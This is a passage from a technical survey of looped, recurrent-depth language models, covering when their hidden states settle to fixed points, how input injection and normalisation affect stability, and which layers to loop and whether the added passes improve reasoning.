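So $y^*$ is a fixed point of the loop that starts one layer later. The same argument applies to blocks with more layers. Each layer's output has its own fixed point, and the state moves through these points in the same order on every pass. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic trajectory. When they plotted the states of retrofitted Llama in two dimensions, the later passes lay on top of one another.

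Attention patterns must settle too. A layer computes its pattern from its input, using the same weights on every pass, so nearly identical inputs give nearly identical patterns. If $X_t$ is the input to a layer's attention step on pass $t$ and $P_t$ is the resulting pattern, the bound is

$$\lVert P_t - P_{t-1} \rVert \le \frac{B\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert X_t - X_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $B$ is the largest size the input can have, $\kappa$ measures the size of the head's query and key weights, and $d$ is the head's dimension. All four models normalise the input to attention, which keeps $B$ finite. The constant in front may be large, so the bound doesn't say how quickly attention settles, only that it must do so if the state does.

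Similar attention patterns across passes don't imply that the hidden state has reached a fixed point. Over eight passes, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes, even in Ouro, whose state doesn't reach a fixed point.

### Why some loops settle and others grow

The two layers of the toy block combine into a single rule, $x_{t+1} = 0.25x_t + 3$. More generally,

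$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + b.$$

If $\rho$ isn't 1, the fixed point is $x^* = b/(1-\rho)$. Subtracting it from both sides shows what happens to the distance from it:

$$x_{t+1} - x^* = \rho\,(x_t - x^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_t - x^* = \rho^t\,(x_0 - x^*).$$

At $\rho = 0.25$, each pass removes three quarters of the remaining error, and $0.25^4 \approx 0.4\%$ is left after four passes. At $\rho = 1$ there is no fixed point unless $b$ is 0, and every pass adds another $b$. With $b = 3$ and a start at 0, the results are:

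| $\rho$ | Fixed point | After 4 passes | Error left | After 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.98 | 0.4% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.63 | 6.3% | 6.00 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8.20 | 31.6% | 11.88 |
| 1 | none | 12 | – | 48 |

Above 1, the state grows faster and faster. A negative $\rho$ makes it overshoot the fixed point on alternate passes.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a matrix $A$ takes the place of $\rho$. Prairie and colleagues write one pass of a looped model as

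$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e),$$

where $e$ is the prelude's output, $B$ is now a matrix, and $R$ contains everything nonlinear that the attention and MLP steps add. Without $R$, the loop settles from any starting state only if the spectral radius of $A$, written $\rho(A)$, is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions.

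Prairie and colleagues found that training runs which diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while the successful runs stayed below 1. This alone wouldn't show which caused the other. But they also took a looped model whose training diverged, constrained $A$, and found that it trained successfully. In Parcae, $A$ is a diagonal matrix with entries

$$A_{ii} = \exp(-\Delta_i e^{a_i}),$$

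where training adjusts $a_i$ and a positive step size $\Delta_i$. Each entry therefore lies between 0 and 1 whatever values training chooses. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, compared with one for the unconstrained design and two for a version that normalised the residual stream.

Dropping $R$ is a drastic simplification, though. The toy rule could also be written as $x_{t+1} = x_t + (3 - 0.75x_t)$. If the bracketed term is what the layers add, then $A$ is 1, yet the state still settles at 4. Conversely, layers that amplify the state could make a loop unstable even with a small $A$. Near a fixed point, stability depends on the Jacobian of the whole block, the matrix that describes how a small change in the state before a pass changes the state after it.

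### Input injection and normalisation

Input injection affects both whether a loop settles and what it settles on. In Huginn and the retrofitted models, a learned matrix combines the old state with the prelude's output at the start of each pass. The half of the matrix that multiplies the old state corresponds to $A$. If its entries are initialised randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$, its spectral radius is close to $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ when the hidden dimension $D$ is large. The common Xavier initialisation sets $\sigma = \sqrt{2/(3D)}$, which gives a radius of about 0.82, so these models tend to start out stable.

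Blayney and colleagues measured the spectral radius after training:

| Model | Spectral radius of $A$ |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

Training hasn't pushed the spectral radius of any of these models above 1. But Huginn normalises the residual stream itself, so the equation with $A$, $B$ and $R$ doesn't describe it, and its spectral radius of 0.24 can't explain why its hidden state settles. Ouro also normalises the residual stream, so the linear analysis doesn't apply to it either. The equation does describe the retrofitted models, but the spectral radius leaves out the contribution of $R$.

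To separate the effects of the design from those of training, Blayney and colleagues ran randomly initialised 12-layer models with different kinds of normalisation, using five random seeds for each. Most designs reached a stable fixed point with input injection, but none did without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable even with injection, and a few deeper models with injection oscillated.

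Cosine similarity made one of the unstable designs look stable. Its states grew without limit, so each new addition changed their direction less and less. In the linear case with $\rho = 1$, the direction of $x_0 + tb$ likewise approaches that of $b$, although every step has the same length. Showing that a loop has settled therefore requires measuring how far the states move as well as how much their direction changes.

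Normalising the state after each pass prevents this growth, but the state can still change direction. Ouro normalises after every pass, and its state keeps drifting. In Huginn, normalisation mainly served to make training work. Geiping and colleagues found that most normalisation arrangements did about equally well in small models, but only theirs trained successfully at full size. Prairie and colleagues found normalisation unnecessary once they had constrained $A$.

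Injection also lets the prompt affect the final state. In the linear case, the fixed point $x^* = b/(1-\rho)$ doesn't depend on the starting state. If the prompt enters only through $x_0$, its influence fades over repeated loops when $\rho$ is below 1, and every question ends in the same final state. With injection, $b$ depends on the prompt, so different questions can have different fixed points.

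A nonlinear loop can have several fixed points, so the prompt might still select one of them. Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that, for almost all settings of the weights, a loop without injection has only isolated fixed points, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This does not by itself rule out a different fixed point for each prompt, because all possible prompts can be numbered too. A more serious limitation is that the effect of a small change in the input dies away exponentially as the state approaches an attracting fixed point. Training then gets almost no signal about how to send different inputs to different fixed points.

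Labovich tested small looped transformers on chess problems, Sudoku and running sums of bits. After training on 32-bit inputs, every version without injection scored 0% on running sums of 512 bits. Some did better on chess and Sudoku, where the input size is fixed, but they scored far below the models with injection on hard problems. These results concern loops that run until they settle. Ouro has no injection, but it makes only 4 passes, so its state can still carry much information about the prompt.

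### Which models settle

Blayney and colleagues ran looped models on 256 GSM8K problems and measured the distance between each layer's state and its state on pass 128, which they used as an approximate fixed point. The states of Huginn, retrofitted Llama and a 770-million-parameter Parcae approached the fixed point within a few passes, while those of Ouro 1.4B kept drifting.

The steps between Ouro's hidden states from one pass to the next became small, but small steps don't guarantee convergence to a fixed point. For example, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit.

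*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* counts a token as settled if the last steps of its hidden state are less than a quarter as long as the first ones.

| Model | Prompt re-enters on every pass | Passes run | Tokens that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, retrofitted OLMo-2, Parcae 1.3B | Yes | 8 or 16 | 98–100% |
| Ouro 1.4B | No | 6 | 10–19% |
| Ouro 1.4B, further trained to reason | No | 6 | 40–62% |
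| Ouro 2.6B | No | 6 | 93–96% |

The hidden states of LoopUS, a converted Qwen3 model, also settled, even though the prompt enters the loop only once. A gate in the loop smooths the changes between passes. These changes can therefore shrink without input injection.

The result for Ouro 2.6B seems to contradict the idea that Ouro drifts, but the test is much weaker than a search for a fixed point. A token whose state moved in steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 could pass, because the fifth step is less than a quarter of the first, but its state would never converge if the pattern continued. Ouro 2.6B may have a fixed point, but six passes are too few to tell.

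The states of tokens in the same text settle after different numbers of passes. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counted a Huginn token as converged once its state changed by less than 2% on every later pass. Some tokens converged before others that came earlier in the text, and position correlated only weakly with when a token converged (a rank correlation of 0.14). In an example from Geiping and colleagues, the state took longest to settle on the key words of the question and at the start of the answer.

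Training can determine whether a loop settles even when the design stays the same. Huang and colleagues trained models of Huginn's type with exactly 5 passes and then ran them for 64. Perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better) rose by more than 25% when training adjusted the weights by tracing errors back through all 5 passes, but by at most 2% when it traced them through only the last 2. A plausible reason is that tracing errors through all 5 passes can fit them as one fixed sequence, whereas tracing through only the last 2 favours a block that improves whatever state it receives.

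### Each pass repeats the stages of an ordinary model

A looped model could spread the stages of inference seen in ordinary models across all its passes, with the early stages in the first pass and the late stages in the last. Or it could repeat all the stages on each pass.

Blayney and colleagues distinguished these possibilities mainly with a mixing score, which measures how widely a layer's attention spreads over the text. If the token at position $i$ gives a share $\alpha_{ij}$ of its attention to position $j$, and the text has $T$ tokens, the score for one head is

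$$\text{mixing score} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i}\alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}}{\ln i}.$$

The numerator is the entropy of the attention shares, and $\ln i$ is its maximum when $i$ positions are available. At position 4, attention to a single token gives 0, an even split between two tokens gives $\ln 2/\ln 4 = 0.5$, and an even split among all four gives 1. The sum leaves out position 1, which has only itself to attend to. The researchers then averaged the scores over a layer's heads and over the texts.

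The scores rose and fell in nearly the same pattern on every pass. Each layer's score quickly became steady, as expected from the argument about attention. To compare this pattern with an ordinary model's, Blayney and colleagues joined the scores from the prelude, one pass and the coda into a single profile and correlated it with the profile of an untied or single-pass model.

| Looped model | Compared with | Average correlation |
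|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

Retrofitted Llama's figure is the highest but the least surprising, because the model began as Llama 3.2 1B and could have kept that model's stages. Eight of the 14 layers in its profile also belong to the prelude and coda, which run only once. Parcae is better evidence because it was trained from scratch, although its training occasionally used a single pass. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained small models with exactly 4 passes and measured the error only after the last pass. These models also developed stages that repeated on each pass, so looped models can develop them without direct pressure to resemble an ordinary model.

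Ouro matched Llama best on its first pass, with a correlation of 0.64. In the 2.6-billion-parameter version, each half of the block went through the stages separately. Its developers had made the 48-layer block by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller model, and the copies apparently kept their original roles.

Huginn is the exception, and Blayney and colleagues suggest this is because its repeated normalisation prevents massive activations, a few extremely large entries in the hidden state that seem to drive the mixing stages in ordinary models. To test this, they disabled the MLP that produces these entries in retrofitted Llama, and the model's profile stopped resembling that of an ordinary model. This supports the explanation, but disabling the MLP also removes everything else it contributes. Huginn's correlation is also a rough measure, because its profile has only eight layers.

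Two readouts from the hidden states also showed repetition within the block. On ARC-Easy, linear probes for the correct answer generally worked best in the middle layers, while the logit lens became more accurate towards the end. Within Ouro's later passes, the lens's accuracy fell and then recovered. Ouro has no coda, so the last layers of its block have to prepare a prediction, and the first layers of the next pass turn it back into a form that the middle layers can use. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose over about the first ten passes and then levelled off, so the state became more informative even though the mixing pattern didn't resemble an ordinary model's.

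The stages aren't specific to reasoning. The mixing profiles on GSM8K were much the same as those on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. The profiles show that a layer does a similar kind of work on each pass, but not that this work is a step in solving the problem.

### Running more passes than in training

Extra passes should do no harm once a model has reached a fixed point, but a model that is still drifting will eventually produce states unlike any it produced in training. The looped models broadly fit this expectation. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro 1.4B did best at the 4 passes it was trained with and got worse from 5 to 8. In *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), going from 4 passes to 6 lowered Ouro 1.4B's accuracy on held-out questions by 14.2 percentage points. Ouro 2.6B, which passed the weaker test for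 settling, still lost 3.4 points. Huginn's performance, by contrast, stays level or improves beyond its usual number of passes.

Because these models differ in size, data and training as well as stability, Blayney and colleagues trained several versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae that differed in how much of the old state each pass carried over. They replaced the matrix $A$ with a single number $\rho$, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The number of passes in training varied at random around a mean of 8, with a maximum of 16. They then ran the trained models for up to 128 passes.

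At $\rho = 1$, the hidden state kept growing and perplexity rose once the model went beyond its trained range. The mixing profile also moved away from the one on pass 16. At $\rho = 0.25$, the state's size, the perplexity and the mixing profile all stayed nearly constant.

This is the best evidence that stability, rather than some other difference between models, makes extra passes safe. The effect of stability isn't perfectly isolated, because $\rho$ also controls how much a pass inherits directly from earlier ones. In the linear part of the loop, a $\rho$ of 0.25 leaves 0.4% of the old state after four passes, whereas a $\rho$ of 1 keeps all of it. A model might need that memory for a long calculation, and losing it wouldn't necessarily raise perplexity on ordinary text.

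The stable model predicted text about as well after 128 passes as after 16, so the additional 112 passes didn't make its predictions worse or clearly improve them.

### Small steps within a larger drift

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model of GPT-2's size in which layer 4 looped by itself, then layers 5 and 6 together, then layer 7 by itself. This let them compare how hidden states move within a loop with how they move from one loop to the next.

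Within each loop, the steps became much smaller over 5 to 10 passes. The researchers describe consecutive steps as increasingly orthogonal, or closer to perpendicular, but the cosine of the angle between them settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training, an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. Each step therefore turned away from the previous one but still pointed largely in the same direction.

For the larger movement, they divided the jump between two loops by the average step within the earlier one:

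$$\text{drift-to-loop ratio} = \frac{\lVert x_{g+1}^{(0)} - x_g^{(K)} \rVert}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lVert x_g^{(k+1)} - x_g^{(k)} \rVert}$$

Here $x_g^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ passes through loop $g$, and $K$ is the number of passes. The ratio was well above 1. Pappone and colleagues conclude that looping makes fine adjustments, while moving to new layers makes coarser ones.

The ratio of the jump to the average step makes the contrast look sharper in longer loops, because later steps are smaller and lower the average. If the steps are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and the jump is 6, the ratio is 2 after two passes and 3.2 after four. Each loop also begins with fresh random noise mixed into its input, which may account for part of the jump. The observation that steps shrink within a loop doesn't depend on the ratio, but it comes from one small model and averages over many tokens.

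In a single looped block with several layers, as in Huginn or retrofitted Llama, the state can be compared after every layer or once per pass. The toy block's state keeps moving between 4 and 3, a change of 1 at each layer, while the change from one pass to the next shrinks to zero. Comparing states once per pass therefore shows ever finer refinement, even though the movements between layers remain large. Both measurements are accurate, but neither alone shows how much useful computation is happening.

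### Orbits and sliders

Not every state in Huginn settles. When Geiping and colleagues plotted the states of individual tokens over many passes, they found some that circled, which they call orbits, and others that kept moving in one direction, which they call sliders. The state of the token "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette followed an orbit, and that of "wrong" in a question about harmful behaviour was a slider. They suggest that orbits could help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, and that the model could use sliders to count passes. They didn't test either idea by changing the states.

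Circling can also have a simpler cause. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) analyses it with the block's Jacobian $J$ at a fixed point $z^*$:

$$z_{t+1} - z^* \approx J\,(z_t - z^*).$$

If an eigenvalue of $J$ is negative, the state overshoots the fixed point and comes back on the next pass. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes it rotate. These movements die away slowly when the eigenvalues' absolute value is just below 1. Damping, which moves the state only part of the way to the block's output, can stop them without changing the fixed points. For example, if each pass multiplies the error by −1.1, the swings grow. Moving only halfway multiplies the error by $0.5 + 0.5 \times (-1.1) = -0.05$ instead, so the state settles almost at once. An orbit could therefore be a side effect of overshooting, with no role in the calculation.

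Orbits and sliders are also very rare. Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set after 128 passes. Without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the question), about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not settle. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their plots, the figure was 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. Replacing that prompt with the same number of padding tokens lowered the share of tokens to 0.05%, so the prompt's length can't explain the whole increase.

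Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds for this classification by eye. The exact percentages depend on those thresholds, but orbits and sliders remained rare under other settings. Even in the problem with the largest orbit, the mixing profile hardly changed from pass to pass. A few orbits could still matter if they occur at tokens that determine the answer. Showing that would require stopping an orbit and checking whether the answer changes.

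### Does settling mean that the model has an answer?

A hidden state can settle on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network trained to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles. In some of its failures, the state converged to a fixed point whose grid was wrong. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, the network kept a stable solution only about 75% of the time, sometimes finding the solution within two passes and then overwriting it. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this problem.

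A loop can be too stable. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) varies the strength of input injection in another Sudoku model. At the trained strength of 0.47, the undamped loop reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of puzzles. At 0.1 it didn't converge. Above 0.7 it converged within a few passes to a single fixed point, but that point no longer solved the puzzle. Similarly, in the linear case, a very small $\rho$ makes the state settle quickly to a value determined by the current input, and the state retains little of any earlier intermediate result.

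In language models, the predicted token and the hidden state can settle at different times. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* records the most likely next token after every pass. In Ouro, Parcae and retrofitted OLMo-2, 76 to 89% of the tokens in the models' answers already had their final prediction after the first pass. Ouro 1.4B's state was still moving on most of those tokens. The prediction depends only on which token scores highest, so the state can change a great deal without changing the prediction. In Huginn, nearly all states settled, but the leading token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times along the way. Those changes must happen before the state stops completely, because the prediction can't change at an exact fixed point.

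There is little sign that harder problems take longer to settle, as they usually should if settling marked the end of a chain of reasoning. Between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH, the share of tokens that settled changed by less than 3 percentage points, and the number of changes in the leading token differed by less than 0.08 per token. However, Huginn's predictions changed 1.7 times per token on sums with three-digit numbers and 1.3 times on sums with one-digit numbers. Averages over all tokens could also hide slower settling on a few difficult ones.

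When Geiping and colleagues halted Huginn once its output probabilities had almost stopped changing, it needed about 3.5 more passes on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. The number of passes evidently depends on the text, but this ordering doesn't seem to reflect how many steps of inference the questions need.

The layers also keep computing at a fixed point. Each one still changes the state, as in the toy block, where layer 1 subtracts 1 and layer 2 adds it back. But every pass repeats the same changes and produces nothing new, so any progress towards the answer must have happened earlier.

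Convergence limits several of the usual tests. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that once a loop has converged, skipping a pass has no effect and successive passes look alike, whatever the model did before. They trained 64 small looped transformers to perfect accuracy on tasks such as tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. On longer strings, accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. In all 50 models with enough correct answers to test, skipping one pass left every correct answer unchanged. The test couldn't distinguish models that had learned a general method from those that hadn't, because they had all finished before the last pass.

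Researchers looking for reasoning in a loop therefore have to study the passes before the hidden state settles. In Parcae and retrofitted Llama, those may be only the first few.

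## Which layers to loop in training, and whether the added passes are used

Huginn and Parcae were trained with looping from the start, so we can learn little from them about where an ordinary model reasons. Other researchers start from an ordinary model and train one of its blocks to loop, which lets them compare blocks. If certain layers already did the reasoning, looping them might help the most.

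### Choosing a block by how little it changes the state

Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025), in *Encode, Think, Decode*, chose which layers to loop by running the 16-layer OLMo-2 1B on web text and measuring the average angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. The angle shrinks quickly over the first layers, levels off, and grows again near the end. They used an algorithm that finds the bend in this curve to end the first part at layer 7, then worked backwards from the output in the same way to set aside the last five layers as a decoder. That left the 8th to 11th layers as the "thinking" block.

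They chose this criterion because, in earlier pruning experiments, removing layers that barely change the direction of the hidden state did little harm to factual recall but lowered reasoning scores. However, they did not use reasoning problems in the measurement, and small, steady changes would also make a block easy to repeat.

OLMo-2 had already completed its main training on 4 trillion tokens. The researchers ran the usual second stage, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, with the block looping a fixed number of times, and trained a separate model for each number of passes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

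| Passes | Layer applications | Factual knowledge | Reading comprehension | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 37.6 | 52.2 | 31.8 | 44.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 38.1 | 56.1 | 31.7 | 51.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 37.6 | 56.1 | 32.6 | 54.4 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 28 | 37.7 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 55.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 56.6 | 4.3 |

The gain of 12.5 points on GSM8K is substantial. The abstract's 36% improvement on MATH is a rise of 1.65 points, and the models with four and five passes scored below the one without a loop. Factual knowledge hardly changed, as one would expect if looping adds computation but not storage. But reading comprehension rose by 6.3 points and BBH by only 1.7, so the gains don't closely follow how much reasoning a test requires.

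Looping the middle 12 layers twice did nearly as well in mathematics as looping the chosen four layers four times. Both take 28 layer applications. The 12-layer loop averaged 29.3% on GSM8K and MATH and the four-layer loop averaged 29.6%, compared with 24.3% without a loop. The four-layer loop had a clearer lead on multi-subject exams, 50.2% to 47.6%. Looping all 16 layers twice used more computation but barely helped in mathematics (25.0%). Keeping some layers outside the loop evidently mattered more for mathematics than picking the right four.

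Koishekenov and colleagues also varied the position of the looped four-layer block, shifting it two layers at a time. The position they had chosen was best for mathematics. A block two layers lower did about as well on most other tasks, and the 4th to 7th layers were best for reading comprehension.

### Growing a model from its middle layers

The grown models in *From Growing to Looping* contain repeated layers without a loop. The researchers copied the middle layers at intervals during training, and each copy could then change independently of the original. The larger grown models went from 4 to 24 layers, four at a time, and needed about 80% of the usual training computation. These are some of the scores for models of that size:

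| Model | Layers stored | Layer applications | Factual questions | Mathematical word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| Ordinary, shallow | 12 | 12 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| Looped, all 12 layers twice | 12 | 24 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Looped, middle 4 of 12 layers four times | 12 | 24 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |

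The reasoning primitives are small synthetic tasks, such as continuing a repeated list of words or finding the value of c after "a=3, b=8, c=a". Ordinary models did about as well on them with 12 layers as with 24, so the grown and looped models' advantage can't come from depth alone. But on word problems, both looped models scored far below the 24-layer ordinary model, and one scored below the 12-layer model too. Across both model sizes in the study, looping improved the word-problem score in only three of six comparisons with an ordinary model that stored the same number of layers.

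The grown and looped models showed similar patterns of activity. In both, late layers influenced the output more than they did in the ordinary model, and predictions kept changing until later in the stack. The attention steps' contributions grew and shrank in a four-layer cycle, and each group of four layers contained one that drew directly on most of the layers before it.

The looped models reuse the same weights, so a four-layer cycle is likely whatever the layers do. The cycle is more informative in the grown model, because its copied layers could have developed different roles but apparently kept similar ones. *From Growing to Looping* interprets these patterns as signs of iterative computation. They suggest that similar operations recur, but repeating an operation does not necessarily advance a chain of inference.

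The study then tested location more directly by training one four-layer block to run twice during the last 15% of training. The researchers tried all six blocks of the 24-layer models. The third and fourth, layers 8 to 11 and 12 to 15 counting from 0, were consistently among the best. Every model in this table had the same extra mathematical text in its training data:

| Model | Test | No loop | Layers 8–11 twice | Layers 12–15 twice |
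|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GSM8K | 10.6 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Ordinary | Reasoning primitives | 39.2 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| Grown | GSM8K | 13.3 | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| Grown | Reasoning primitives | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.6 |

The ranking of the two blocks is uncertain. Their scores differ by 11 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems in the ordinary model, and the grown model did better on the primitives with the higher block. The training text had a much larger effect than the loop, raising the ordinary model's GSM8K score from 2.4% to 10.6%. The best loop added two more percentage points.

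### Copying from context as an alternative explanation

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, may explain some of these gains. In an October follow-up, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared models of up to 3 billion parameters. The largest grown model's lead over the ordinary model on GSM8K widened to about 7 points with more worked examples, but the looped model's lead nearly disappeared at eight examples.

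In a smaller controlled experiment, models had to label an image after seeing eight labelled ones. The labels changed in every sequence, so memorising them didn't help. Grown and looped models learned the task earlier than an ordinary 12-layer model, but so did an ordinary 4-layer model. Having few distinct layers to train may therefore explain why the grown and looped models learned earlier, without any benefit from repeated computation.

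Kapl and colleagues also traced induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, back through training. In the grown model, most of the strong ones descended from heads that were already induction heads when the model was shallow. Disabling them hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. This may help explain the results on reasoning primitives, since continuing a list and looking up a variable both depend on finding an earlier occurrence of the same item. Growth might help largely by spreading a good copying mechanism across the layers.

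### Fitting a loop to a finished model

McLeish and colleagues make larger changes to the original stack. For the 22-layer model TinyLlama, they keep layers 0 to 3 as the prelude, discard layers 4 to 9, loop layers 10 to 17, and use layers 18 to 21 as the coda. This worked better than choosing which layers to discard with a standard pruning method. The best choice of layers to loop therefore depends on more than how much removing each one would harm the original model.

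Training a loop takes a lot of compute, so they raise the average number of passes gradually to 32 and trace errors back through at most the last 8. They estimate that a pass takes about 6 operations per weight and token if training traces errors through it, and 2 if it doesn't. With 32 passes, tracing errors through only the last 8 reduces the operations per weight and token in the block from $32 \times 6 = 192$ to $8 \times 6 + 24 \times 2 = 96$.

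With the same amount of training computation, the converted models did better in mathematics than the original models did with further ordinary training. *Encode, Think, Decode* lacks a comparison at equal computation, because its looped models used more computation on the same text.

Starting from trained weights also helped. McLeish and colleagues trained two looped models of the same shape on about 120 billion tokens, one built from Llama layers and the other from random weights. After 1,000 steps, extra passes improved the Llama-based model's score on HellaSwag, while the random-weights model's score was still close to chance. They estimate that the random-weights model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. But the Llama-based model also started with a trained prelude and coda, so the comparison doesn't show how much the looped layers contributed.

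### Problems longer than those in training

*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) loops the middle 12 of the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The task is to follow a list of rules such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve" for a given number of steps. During most of training, the model had to give the right intermediate name after every pass. A problem with 15 steps therefore gets 15 passes.

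Shapiro measured reach as the number of steps at which accuracy falls to about 71%.

| Longest chain with supervised steps | Reach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.75 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 9.01 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 11.61 | 1.45 |
| 12 | 17.93 | 1.49 |

The ratio is steady only after enough training. With the same number of training steps, different random seeds gave a reach of 6.95 to 9.01 for chains of up to 6. Beyond the limit, accuracy falls steeply. The model trained on 12 steps scored 85.9% at 16 steps, 46.1% at 20 and 10.9% at 22.

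A version of the model that wrote out its steps scored 127 out of 128 on ten-step problems, 13 out of 128 on eleven-step problems, and 0 on longer ones. Shapiro suggests that long written chains become incoherent in such a small model. In the timing test, though, this version typically produced 96 tokens at every difficulty because of a fixed limit. Its scores may have dropped suddenly because longer answers did not fit within the limit, which makes the looped model's advantage beyond ten steps hard to judge.

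The loop learned a fairly narrow skill. Before training on everyday wording, it answered only 17–20% of questions that described the same task in terms of people handing over a token or looking up contacts. Further training raised this to 79–86%.

A looped model can solve longer problems than it was trained on without benefiting from more passes than it was trained with. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model trained with eight passes on puzzles of up to eight dependent steps. On one kind of puzzle, its accuracy stayed at or above 75% up to 3 steps after one pass, 6 after two and 11 after four, so four passes were enough for puzzles longer than any in training. Running more than eight passes didn't help.

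### Controls on the added passes

Researchers commonly test whether a model uses its passes by stopping the loop early and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, point out that stopping early also gives the output layers states they didn't receive in training, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from this mismatch.

Their own model, Sona, has 543 million parameters and was always trained with eight passes, four through one block and then four through a second. At each pass it receives a learned vector that marks the pass number. The researchers ran it with different schedules of passes on 200 mathematical texts and measured prediction loss in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

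| Schedule | Loss |
|---|---|
| First block once | 2.64 |
| First block 8 times, always marked as pass 1 | 1.96 |
| First block 8 times, marked 1 to 4, then 4 each time | 2.00 |
| Normal order: each block 4 times | 1.22 |

Stopping after one pass raises the loss by 1.43 nats. Dau and colleagues attribute 48% of this increase to the number of block applications, 55% to the second block, and −3% to "distinct" passes. They conclude that distinct passes within a block contribute almost nothing.

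The word "distinct" is misleading here because the first block in the second schedule still receives its own latest output each time, which is looping. The second and third schedules differ only in the pass markers. Their losses are similar, so the markers hardly matter, and the fall from 2.64 to 1.96 could come from useful computation in the repeated passes. Adding the first pass's contribution eight times, without rerunning the block, would better test whether the later passes contribute anything new.

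The researchers' evidence about mismatched outputs is stronger. Refitting the output temperature at each stopping point removed about a quarter of the 1.43-nat gap. They also trained an earlier version of Sona for 1,000 more steps, varying the number of passes from 1 to 8, and the gap between one pass and eight fell from 1.40 to 0.12 nats. Training for 1,000 steps with the number of passes fixed at eight left the gap at 1.39.

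Most of the original gap therefore arose because the model had never learned to answer early. After the extra training, its loss with one pass was 1.70, compared with 1.44 with eight passes before that training. The later passes may account for this 0.26-nat difference, though more training with varied numbers of passes might have closed it. Sona is also undertrained, so its passes may be less useful than those of a fully trained model.

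Huginn, which was trained with a varying number of passes, gave quite different results. Going from 1 pass to 32 lowered its loss by about 1.8 nats, and refitting the temperature accounted for none of the drop. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 16 passes. These passes help Huginn predict mathematical text, but the measurement doesn't distinguish reasoning from other kinds of refinement.

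### Whether harder problems use more depth

Csordás et al. and Hu et al. found no sign that harder problems use more depth, but they averaged over all the tokens in an answer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence et al., 2026) tested untied models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions with one-word answers. Each question contains a story that gives a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's".

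In all of them, the logit lens showed family words from about two thirds of the way up the layers. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer first appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also answered poorly, so there was less successful reasoning to locate.

The researchers also changed one relation in a story and patched hidden states to see when that information reached the last token. With longer chains, models generally began combining information earlier and used more layers to do so. The evidence of adaptive depth was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models trained further on the task, especially when that training didn't have to preserve general language ability.

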